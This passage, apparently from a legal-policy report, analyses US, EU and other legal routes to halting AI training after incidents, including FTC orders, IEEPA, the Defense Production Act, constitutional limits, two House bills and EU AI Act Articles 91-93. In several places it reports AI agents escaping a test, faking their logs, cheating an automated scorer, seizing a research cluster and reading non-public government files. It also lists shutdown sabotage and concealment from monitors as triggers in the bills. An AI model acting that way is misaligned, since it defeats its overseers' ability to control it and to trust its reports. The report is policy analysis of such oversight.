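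### Outside assessors and orders to delete models

The FTC settles many cases through consent orders, which often last 20 years and carry fines if the company breaks them. An order can require the company to hire an outside assessor, but these assessments can fail. Under a 2012 order, the accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook's privacy programme every two years. It reported that the programme had worked effectively between February 2015 and February 2017. During that period, Facebook had learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data, and it had not told the users.

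The FTC's 2019 order against Facebook, which came with a $5 billion penalty, required the assessor to gather and test evidence itself rather than rely mainly on what managers said. An order against an AI developer should do the same, and it would also need to be specific. In 2018 an appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order's requirement of "reasonable" data security was too vague to enforce. To avoid the same weakness, an order could require the developer to detect a staged escape within an hour, rather than to monitor its agents adequately.

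The FTC has also ordered companies to delete AI models. In 2021 it required Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, to delete facial-recognition models built with its users' photos. The FTC had alleged that the company misled users about how it used facial recognition and whether it deleted their photos. Deletion is meant to keep a company from benefiting from its deception. That reasoning doesn't apply well to a hacking incident, where the model's training data may have been lawful. Deleting the model would also destroy evidence that an auditor needs.

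### The FTC's inquiry and the state lawsuits

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had opened the inquiry in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs* reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, so the breach cannot have originally prompted it.

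In October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The demands covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By early November it had taken no formal action against either company.

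Such demands can produce documents and sworn answers, which would help establish when a company learned of an incident. But they do not bring in independent experts to run the models, and training can continue during legal disputes over the documents. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Reuters in September that records showed AI systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. That view makes it easier to hold the companies responsible, but gives him less reason to seek a halt over loss of control. The inquiry also covers METR, which complicates any plan to appoint METR as an auditor.

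State attorneys general are asking courts for something closer to a halt on some AI development. On 14 October, eight states filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The suits mostly concern harm to young ChatGPT users. They also seek to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).

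A state court could in principle grant an order limiting OpenAI's future research, but the judge would have to connect that limit to injuries that a chatbot allegedly caused. There is also no agreed test for whether a model is aligned with human values, so OpenAI could reasonably say that it would not know how to comply.

### Emergency economic powers

The president can act faster under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the basis of most US sanctions. After declaring a national emergency, the president can block the use of property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Since 2001 the act has also allowed the government to block property while it investigates. In principle this looks much like the remedy, because the Treasury could freeze a research cluster and license its reopening after an auditor reports.

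It would be a poor fit for most of the 2026 incidents, because the emergency has to involve a threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. An American company's agent escaping from the company's own test is not such a threat, though a foreign intelligence service stealing the model's weights might be.

Lawyers would also argue about whether foreign investment in a developer counts as a foreign interest in its computers. OpenAI and Anthropic both have foreign investors, and the Treasury has traditionally interpreted "interest" very broadly. A developer would reply that a shareholder owns part of the company, not its computers. The developer's argument seems better, since otherwise a president could freeze almost any large American company during an emergency.

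IEEPA also bars the president from restricting the exchange of "informational materials". In 2020 federal judges blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on the video app TikTok partly for that reason. Harvard Law Review considers this exception a serious problem for any attempt to use IEEPA to limit access to Fable 5. The exception would matter less for a halt on training, because a training run doesn't send information to the public.

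The Supreme Court read the act narrowly in February 2026, when it held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the power to "regulate" imports did not include imposing tariffs. A freeze has firmer support in the text, which expressly mentions blocking property. But a freeze can last for years. In 2006 the Treasury froze the assets of KindHearts, an Ohio charity, while it investigated suspected links to terrorism. In 2009, while the freeze was still in place, a federal judge ruled that the government had violated the charity's constitutional rights by acting without a warrant and without properly explaining its reasons.

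### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct industry for national defence, which the act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. The government mostly uses it to put its own orders ahead of other customers'. The act also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. Most of these powers expire unless Congress periodically renews them.

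A government lawyer could argue that a research cluster is a facility under the Defense Production Act, and that the president may therefore allocate it away from a dangerous training run. But Congress passed the act to get things made, and leaving scarce processors idle does not increase the supply of computing. The act also sets extra conditions before a president can control how a material is distributed in the civilian market. The government could displace the training run by placing an urgent order for the same computing time, but it would have to pay for that time and have a genuine defence use for it.

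A president could not gain the missing authority by declaring the matter urgent. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that he had no authority to do so.

The act is more useful for collecting information, because it lets the government demand records, take testimony and inspect premises. In 2023 President Biden invoked it in an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety test results. Supporters cited the act's broad power to study the industries that defence depends on. Critics, including Republican lawmakers and business groups, said that a law about defence supplies could not support a permanent reporting duty for commercial software. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before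 a court had ruled on the dispute. A single demand for records after a breach would be easier to defend, but the act has no procedure for making a company's restart depend on a private auditor's verdict.

### Old laws and new powers

Courts have become less willing to let officials stretch statutes in this way. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. The major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), requires an agency to point to clear authorisation from Congress when it claims a power of great economic and political significance.

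The most instructive case concerns a temporary halt on evictions. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped landlords in most of the country from evicting tenants, relying on a 1944 law that allows measures against the spread of disease and gives examples such as fumigation and pest extermination. Although the emergency was real and the order was due to expire within weeks, the Supreme Court let evictions resume in 2021 because the agency was very likely claiming more power than Congress had given it.

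A developer facing a halt would argue that an agency able to idle one cluster could idle the whole industry. The government would reply that it was acting against only one company, after a proven breach. That reply would be fairly convincing if the FTC had persuaded a judge that the company was breaking consumer law, since the FTC routinely seeks injunctions, but much less convincing if the Commerce Department tried to stop domestic training under a law on exports.

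### A 45-day halt under the Constitution

Congress could solve this problem with a clear statute, but the Constitution would still limit how an authority used it. Suppose an authority with an express power ordered a developer to idle 100,000 processors for 45 days, at a cost of roughly $216 million.

The first constitutional objection would probably be that the developer had no hearing. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from taking away property without due process of law, which normally means notice and a chance to respond beforehand. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the government had stopped a man's disability benefits before giving him a full hearing. The Supreme Court weighed how much he stood to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much extra safeguards would reduce it, and the public interest, including the cost of a hearing. It ruled for the government, partly because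 the decision to stop benefits rested mostly on medical reports and he could recover the money later if he won.

A suspended developer could not recover the lost weeks in the same way, which is a reason to hear from the company first when there is time. A hearing is unlikely to change much if the company has admitted the breach or its logs plainly show it. But if the two sides disagree about a technical finding, as they did over the Fable 5 jailbreak, even two days of written argument could prevent an expensive error.

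The public interest in acting immediately is strongest while agents may still be loose. It is weaker when the incident happened months ago, although a regulator that has just learned of an old breach may not know whether the danger has passed. A sensible compromise would be to halt the work for a few days, hear the company's case, and then decide whether to extend the halt to the full 45 days.

*Barry v. Barchi* (1979) supports suspending someone before a hearing in some cases. New York suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after his horse tested positive for a drug. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could do this without a prior hearing, because the test gave it good grounds and it had a strong interest in honest racing. But the trainer won because the law did not guarantee him a prompt hearing afterwards, so he could have served his whole suspension before anyone ruled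 on his objections.

A developer that got its hearing on day 40 would have the same complaint. Congress could borrow a deadline from surface mining law. Inspectors can close a mine immediately if it puts the public in imminent danger, but officials must then answer a request for temporary relief within five days. The Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). A 45-day halt would probably satisfy due process if it came with a similar deadline and a written statement of reasons, which Anthropic did not get in June.

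The developer might also demand compensation, because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) makes that claim difficult. A regional agency had stopped most building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it prepared a development plan. The Supreme Court rejected the landowners' argument that a complete ban on using their land, even a temporary one, automatically entitled them to payment. It said courts should consider all the circumstances, including the economic damage, what the owner could reasonably have expected and the nature of the government's action. It also suggested that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special scepticism.

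A 45-day halt is less than a twentieth as long as the Tahoe moratoria. Processors lose value much faster than lakeside land, but if a processor is useful for five years, 45 days is still only about 2.5% of its life. The developer would also keep its machines and models. Compensation therefore looks unlikely unless the authority kept renewing the order. Compensation would be more likely if the government used the idle processors for its own work. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court required the government to pay properly for a laundry the army took over during the Second World War.

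The audit raises a separate problem under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because it penalized hotels for refusing without first letting them have a neutral official review the demand. The Court allows more intrusive inspections in a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms sales, but AI development is not yet one of them. A developer should therefore be able to challenge an auditor's demands before a judge. The suspension order could require the developer to preserve the disputed logs and checkpoints until the judge rules.

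## Two bills that would create a suspension power

Two bills introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 would give the federal government an express power to halt AI work. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsor the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Congress had passed neither bill by the start of December.

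OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach two days before the bills appeared, and Anadolu called that disclosure the immediate catalyst for the Kill Switch Act. The disclosure may explain the bill's timing but not its wording, because the copy on Lieu's website is timestamped 13 July, a week before OpenAI connected its agents to the attack.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
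| Who is covered | Companies that offer others an AI system that took over $100 million of computing to develop, and that earned at least $500 million from it the year before | Any developer that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations |
| Trigger | A "covered incident" outside structured testing | An "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| What the government can halt | Running a model and access to it; the bill does not list training | Development, deployment and internal use, in whole or in part |
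| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Duration | No limit | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable |
| Review | Request for reconsideration within 48 hours; federal appeals court | Hearing at the Commerce Department; federal district court once the order is final |
| Maximum penalty for disobeying | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison if wilful |
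| Role of the audit | Checks that the company obeyed the order | Can lead to an order or follow an incident, but the bill does not require one before a restart |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after determining that a covered incident had occurred. The Secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A covered incident is any of the following:

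- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a model's unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

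Only one of these requires anyone to have suffered harm, so the list covers much more than California's reporting law. But the incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as adversarial testing in a controlled environment to find a system's flaws. A government lawyer could argue that the exclusion stops applying once an agent escapes, because it is no longer in a controlled environment. The company would point to "other structured testing", which the bill leaves undefined. That phrase seems to cover tests without a controlled environment, so the company probably has the better argument.

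The exclusion would do less damage if it covered only conduct that stayed inside systems the developer controls.

The order could require the company to stop running a model, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down. The bill introduces this list with "may include", so the Secretary could claim that a proportionate response also included stopping a training run. Given the Supreme Court's ruling on the eviction halt, a court would probably hesitate to find such a power in a list that does not mention training. An order to stop running a model would still interrupt its reinforcement learning, but it would not stop the developer from training a successor from scratch.

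The order has no expiry date, and the Secretary does not have to state what would end it. A company can ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and if five days pass without an answer, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Meanwhile, it might have to negotiate to find out how it could restore its models, as Anthropic did last June.

The bill's audit requirement is narrow. Once the company confirms that it has carried out the order, CISA must verify this through an audit, an on-site inspection or other forensic review. This check is useful, but the bill doesn't require anyone to find out why the incident happened or whether the model is safe to restart. The Secretary could use the bill's subpoena power to investigate those questions, and the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, but the bill doesn't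 make the restart conditional on the findings.

The revenue test counts income from the technology in the previous calendar year, and a model released in June has none. If "technology" means a single model rather than a product line such as ChatGPT, a company could argue that its newest models do not count towards the test until the following year at the earliest. CISA could fix this, because the bill requires it to update by rule which companies and systems are covered. CISA has no such power over the definition of a covered incident, so it could not remove the exclusion for testing.

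### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an emergency power much closer to a compute suspension. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California's law does, with the same threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

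The bill defines "imminent" loosely, as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. Read literally, this definition requires the risk to exist now, but the disaster need not be close. A developer would argue that the ordinary meaning of "imminent" should also matter. Courts usually follow a statute's own definitions, so the government would probably win, though it would still have to show that a disaster on this scale was foreseeable.

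The Secretary of Commerce could tailor an order, for instance by allowing an activity only when specified safeguards are in place. An order could therefore forbid a developer to run a model without its public safeguards, but leave the developer's other work unrestricted. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. It would bind anyone who knowingly helped the developer violate it, probably including a cloud provider that kept supplying machines for the forbidden work.

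However, the order must identify the models it applies to, so it is poorly suited to idling a research cluster when nobody is sure what is running there. Commerce could name every model the developer keeps on the cluster, but it would need evidence that each one presented a catastrophic risk.

An order is provisional at first, and the Secretary can issue it on a preliminary determination. Before that, the developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard, unless the danger leaves no time. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and Commerce then has 30 days to hold it and decide. A developer that waited until the last day to ask might not get an answer until day 40, which raises the due-process problem in *Barry v. Barchi*.

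To continue the halt, the Secretary must make a written finding, with reasons, and issue a final order. The final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, on a fresh finding. One provisional and one final order could stop work for up to 135 days. Idling 100,000 processors that rent for $2 an hour each would cost $648 million over that period. An audit of a complicated breach might take two to four months, so it would usually outlast the provisional order but could probably be finished within the two orders combined.

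At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and give the developer the information behind it. This is fairer than making the company prove that its model is safe, but the bill does not define "adequate", and the Secretary or an officer the Secretary chooses makes the decision. Except on constitutional claims, no court can review a provisional order until a final one follows. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, it might never face ordinary judicial review. The public might not hear of it either, because the bill requires Commerce to publish final orders but not provisional ones, though Congress would receive a copy within three days.

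Section 8 is strongest on release conditions. Every order must state the criteria for lifting it and describe any corrective action that would remove the risk. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets the criteria, and has 14 days to answer a request to lift it.

No audit has to take place first. The Secretary could make an auditor's report one of the criteria, but must also lift the order if the activity no longer presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore end the suspension before the auditors finished, for instance by showing that a simple repair had removed the danger. Keeping the machines idle after that would be hard to justify, but the government would then need another way to make the company cooperate with the investigation.

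### Licensed auditors and the two 72-hour deadlines

The bill does provide another way. It gives larger developers more duties. A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor for a yearly compliance audit, which checks whether the developer follows the framework. A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period, must also retain a federally licensed independent verification organisation (IVO).

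The IVO continuously assesses whether the developer's safety measures are adequate, meaning that they ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, credits the bill with a mechanism for halting deployment but objects that AI companies would still make the first cost-benefit decision about releasing a dangerous model.

An IVO would be in a much stronger position than the assessors who signed agreements with OpenAI in November. It would have a legal right to unredacted records, systems and staff, and would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. It would also have to describe any important limits on its access. The developer would still choose which licensed IVO to hire. To offset this, the bill would require IVOs to show they are independent of the AI industry,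 and an IVO could lose its licence if models it has approved turn out to be unsafe.

If an IVO determines that a model's safety measures fall short in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who decides whether to issue an emergency order. The audit therefore comes before any suspension, the reverse of the order in the remedy proposed for an undisclosed incident. This makes a mistaken halt less likely, but it also means that suspension depends on the IVO finding the problem.

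The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could require a very large developer to obtain an extra assessment after an incident. The fine for refusing would be up to $1 million a day. If the Secretary also suspended the model and made a satisfactory assessment one of the criteria for lifting the order, the government would have nearly the full remedy. The bill allows this combination but does not require it.

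In the early years there might be nobody to do the assessment. Section 8 does not delay the emergency power, so the Secretary could use it as soon as the bill became law. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules for IVOs, and developers would not be required to retain one until a year after the first suitable IVO got its licence. If the president signed the bill on 1 January 2027, that requirement would probably begin in the second half of 2028.

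The other 72-hour deadline is for reporting incidents, and it applies to developers of every size. It starts when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred. This is better than a deadline that starts when the company itself determines that an incident has occurred, because the company can put off that determination. The bill also covers any loss of control of a model, whether or not anyone was hurt, so it reaches many incidents that California's law misses. But it does not define "loss of control" or specify whose knowledge within the company counts.

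Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who cosponsored the bill, said in a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that the Hugging Face breach was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But the bill would keep incident reports confidential. State attorneys general could opt in to receive them, and Congress would get anonymised totals once a year.

### The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches under both bills

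The Hugging Face breach looks like a covered incident under the Kill Switch Act because agents faked entries in their activity logs and many were trying to cheat the automated scorer, which OpenAI did not intend. But all this began in a test of hacking ability. Anadolu concluded that the breach would not necessarily have activated the bill, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) lists this as an open question. The later takeover of OpenAI's research cluster might be a stronger case because it is harder to describe as part of a test.

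Broadband Breakfast adds that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, whereas OpenAI had not released the model that did most of the damage. The bill is arguably broader, because although a company must offer an expensive AI system to others to be covered, the definition of a covered incident does not require the model involved to be one that the company offers. If a court read the bill more narrowly, Homeland Security could have shut down GPT-5.6 Sol, which had customers and played a minor part in the attack, but not the research model.

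Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by 23 July, three days after it connected its agents to the attack, but it had already told the public by then. A report about the agent that reached the internet in late May would have been more valuable. That report would have been due more than a month before the attack if the event counted as a loss of control and if what the team that saw it knew counted as OpenAI's knowledge.

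Commerce would have had a plausible case for an emergency order in July. Hundreds of agents had joined an attack on another company, OpenAI had taken about a week to notice, and agents had gained control of one of its clusters. The government would still have had to explain how this could lead to $1 billion in damage, since the agents had obtained only a limited amount of private data.

An order served on 21 July could have lasted until 4 September without a final order. METR and Redwood published their findings on 26 August, so the Secretary would have had nine days to read them. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. An order covering that run would have kept it idle for at most one more week. More importantly, the Secretary rather than OpenAI would have decided whether the conditions for restarting were met.

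Neither bill would have helped much in the Medicare case. A loss-of-control scenario under the Kill Switch Act requires an unintended goal, but OpenAI wanted the agent to research medical spending, and only the agent's method was unauthorised. OpenAI could therefore deny that a covered incident had occurred, even if the agent had not been in a structured test. If the breach did count, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, which is 15 days after the latest date on which it could have learned of the breach and two weeks before it told Australia.

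If reading non-public files on a government portal counts as a loss of control, the FRONTIER deadline would have expired on 15 August. By 10 September, a missing report would have been 26 days late and could have cost OpenAI up to $26 million, a much stronger deterrent than California's maximum of $1 million. But a suspension would have been hard to justify after an intrusion that did little known harm. The Secretary would have needed separate evidence that similar agents could cause a disaster.

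A timely report might not have helped Services Australia either, because both bills require the developer to notify the US government but not the victim.

### Concealment as a ground for suspension

Neither bill makes failure to disclose an incident a ground for suspension. The Kill Switch Act treats concealment by a model as a covered incident, but not concealment by the company. A company that reports late faces a fine of up to $2 million a day. The attorney general can also sue for "appropriate relief". A government lawyer might stretch that phrase to include a temporary halt, but a judge would more naturally order the company to file its report.

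Under the FRONTIER Act, the attorney general can seek fines and an injunction "ensuring compliance" with the reporting rules, which again suggests that a court would order the company to report. One disclosure duty in the bill could stop training: a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model unless it has filed a statement giving its address, main owners and contacts. In theory, a court could halt a company's training for failing to file this statement, but not for hiding a breach.

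Concealment would still matter as evidence, because the Secretary has to judge whether the company controls its models and could not rely on its word. This seems sufficient when the hidden incident was plainly dangerous, but it fails when nobody outside the company can yet tell how dangerous the incident was, as is often the case after concealment. Congress could fix this by allowing a provisional order of a few weeks when a developer has knowingly hidden a reportable incident. The order would be lifted only if an auditor confirmed that the danger had passed.

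### One federal route

The FRONTIER Act would also take powers away from the government. Section 8 would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block any attempt to do so by other means.

The clause might not have prevented the export-control letter that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Whether it applies depends on the government's reason for acting. The letter gave no reason, and officials could have cited concerns about espionage. The Federal Trade Commission could also still act against a developer that had deceived its customers.

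If Congress passed both bills as written, the clause would prevent any other law from authorising a halt on catastrophic-risk grounds unless that law expressly referred to section 8. The Kill Switch Act does not refer to it, so a company that Homeland Security ordered to shut down could argue that the order was unenforceable. The department would answer that it was responding to an incident that had already happened, not to a risk. Congress could avoid the dispute by adding a sentence to either bill.

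The bill would also bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets of this ban. The ban does not mention suspending training, so a state could perhaps create a power to do that, but it could not require an outside audit before training restarts.

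AVERI, the non-profit that promotes outside audits, called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, it asked Congress to leave state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready and to clarify some of the auditing provisions. The first request is reasonable, because the bill would give developers a year to publish their federal safety frameworks but does not delay the loss of state powers.

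### Other proposals in Congress

Most other federal proposals contain one part of the remedy. For the ROOT CAUSE Act, which House Republicans introduced in November, that part is investigation. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that the act would create a board at CISA to determine the causes of major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. The board could not regulate anyone, and its findings could not be the basis for civil or criminal liability. Those limits might make companies more willing to talk to the board, but it could not keep a model switched off while it investigated.

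The American AI Security Act, from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would require the National Security Agency to review powerful models before their release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline. The review would delay a release but would not halt training, and it would not cover a model that the company never meant to release.

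Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes several proposals from senators. Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have a bill that would let people sue the developers and operators of agents that hack them. Maria Cantwell's policy framework would require prompt reports of serious incidents, including loss of control over agents, and Mark Warner's would create a federal process for testing models. Bernie Sanders's industry-wide pause comes closest to a suspension among the Senate proposals. In the House, Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards exist. Neither Sanders's pause nor Khanna's prohibition would depend on an audit of a particular incident.

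### The position in December 2026

The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu told Bloomberg Government on 9 November that Congress could pass it in the lame-duck session, which ends when the new Congress starts on 3 January. On 18 November House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-highest post in the House, which should help him get the bill onto the agenda next year if this Congress doesn't pass it.

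The FRONTIER Act went to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and had 11 cosponsors by mid-November. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, an original cosponsor, wanted to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face breach and to hold a committee vote in September.

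On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill. It would override only state laws that protect the public less than the federal law would, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also widen incident reporting and require audits of work in which AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not published the full text by the end of November, so it is unclear whether she has changed section 8. Lieu, who also opposes using federal law to limit stronger state rules, is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

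Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them by 3 January, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. President Trump could veto a bill, and overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. A suspension power would therefore need either his signature or a good deal of Republican support.

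## Powers in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia

While Congress debated its two bills, the European Union already had a law that let it force an AI model off its market. Neither the UK nor Australia had an equivalent at the start of December 2026, although a parliamentary committee in each country had just asked for new controls on developers. The practical difficulty for all three is that most of the leading developers, and probably most of their research clusters, are in the United States.

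### The European Union's four powers

The AI Act gives the European Commission four powers over companies that provide general-purpose models, and the Commission has been able to use them since 2 August 2026. It has exclusive authority over these models, according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*, so national regulators cannot use these powers.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
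| Information (Article 91) | Request the provider's documentation and any further information it needs | The information is necessary to check compliance, or the Commission's scientific panel has made a reasoned request for it |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to test it | The information already gathered is not enough to judge compliance, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |
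| Measures (Article 93) | Request compliance, risk mitigation, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | The measure is necessary and appropriate; mitigation also requires an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| Fines (Article 101) | Fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider intentionally or negligently broke the rules, or refused information, access or a requested measure |

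The Commission does not need evidence of wrongdoing to request information from a provider. Its request must state the legal basis, the purpose, the information it wants and the deadline, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 91*. After a breach, it could probably ask for the agents' logs and for records of who knew about the incident. A provider that refuses or gives misleading answers risks a fine.

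An evaluation under Article 92 is the closest EU equivalent of an independent audit. Any outside experts must be independent of AI developers, and the Commission can request access to the model, including its source code. But the evaluation would be of a model, and many of the questions after an undisclosed incident are about the company. Article 92 does not mention interviewing employees or reading their messages, so the Commission would have to obtain that evidence through written requests.

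In the consolidated text of the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal mainly with documentation, copyright and appointing a representative in the EU. That clause omits Article 55, which contains the duty to report serious incidents. The Commission could therefore fine a provider for hiding an incident, but before demanding safety repairs it would have to evaluate the model and find a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk.

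Read literally, the article lets the Commission ask the provider to withdraw the model without evaluating it first. Although withdrawal is the harshest measure, it has the loosest threshold, because the article requires only that it be necessary and appropriate. In practice, the EU's courts require measures to be proportionate, and the Commission would have trouble defending a withdrawal if it had not examined the model.

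Article 93 also allows something like the full remedy by agreement. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding. To avoid losing its European customers, a developer might well offer, for example, to keep a training run paused until independent experts had reported. Article 101 lists refusing a requested measure as a ground for a fine, but it does not expressly list breaking a commitment.

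These articles do not let officials enter a cluster and switch it off. If a provider refuses a measure, the Commission can fine it. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million. That is in the same range as the estimated $216 million cost of idling 100,000 processors for 45 days, but a developer that expected to lose much more from a delayed product might prefer to pay the fine.

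### Whether Article 93 can stop training

Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI never sold. Whether the Commission could halt work on a model like that depends on how far the AI Act applies before a model reaches the market.

On the narrow reading, the act doesn't apply at that stage. It exempts research, testing and development of a model before its release, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for that work. The wording of Article 93 supports this reading. According to the definitions in SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, "making available on the market" means supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, and a company cannot withdraw a model it has never supplied. The definition of systemic risk also requires that the risk can spread "across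 the value chain", meaning through the businesses that build on a model, and an internal model may have none.

The broad reading relies on Article 55, which requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. Providers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the act's computing threshold, which can happen during training. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission treated a model's lifecycle as starting with its first large training run. The Commission could therefore argue that "mitigation measures" include pausing a training run.

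The broad reading is plausible for a model that is already on the EU market and that the developer is still training or running internally, as OpenAI was with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. If the breach had happened after 2 August, when the Commission's powers became enforceable, the Commission could arguably have asked OpenAI to stop running Sol without its usual filters. But Sol accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved. For the research model that accounted for the rest, the narrow reading seems stronger, because the exemption for development would mean little if the Commission could use Article 93 to stop development.

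The Commission could also act indirectly by restricting a developer's public models until the developer paused its internal work. This would put heavy pressure on a company with many European customers. The company would reply that its public model was safe and that the Commission was punishing one product for the faults of another. That would be a good argument unless the two models shared a defect or the company had lost control of the cluster where it kept both.

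The EU's AI Act covers any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and foreign providers generally need a representative in the EU who can receive the Commission's requests. A training run in Texas could therefore be subject to Article 93 if that article is read broadly. But because the cluster would be outside the EU, the Commission would have to rely on the company or on US officials to confirm that the run had stopped.

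The Commission does not appear to have used these powers. OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, and Constantin pointed out in early September that the Commission could already require a provider to withdraw a model. By early December there was no public sign that the Commission had requested a measure under Article 93 or fined a model provider under Article 101. It may have sent requests for information, which it does not have to announce.

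### The British data-centre amendment

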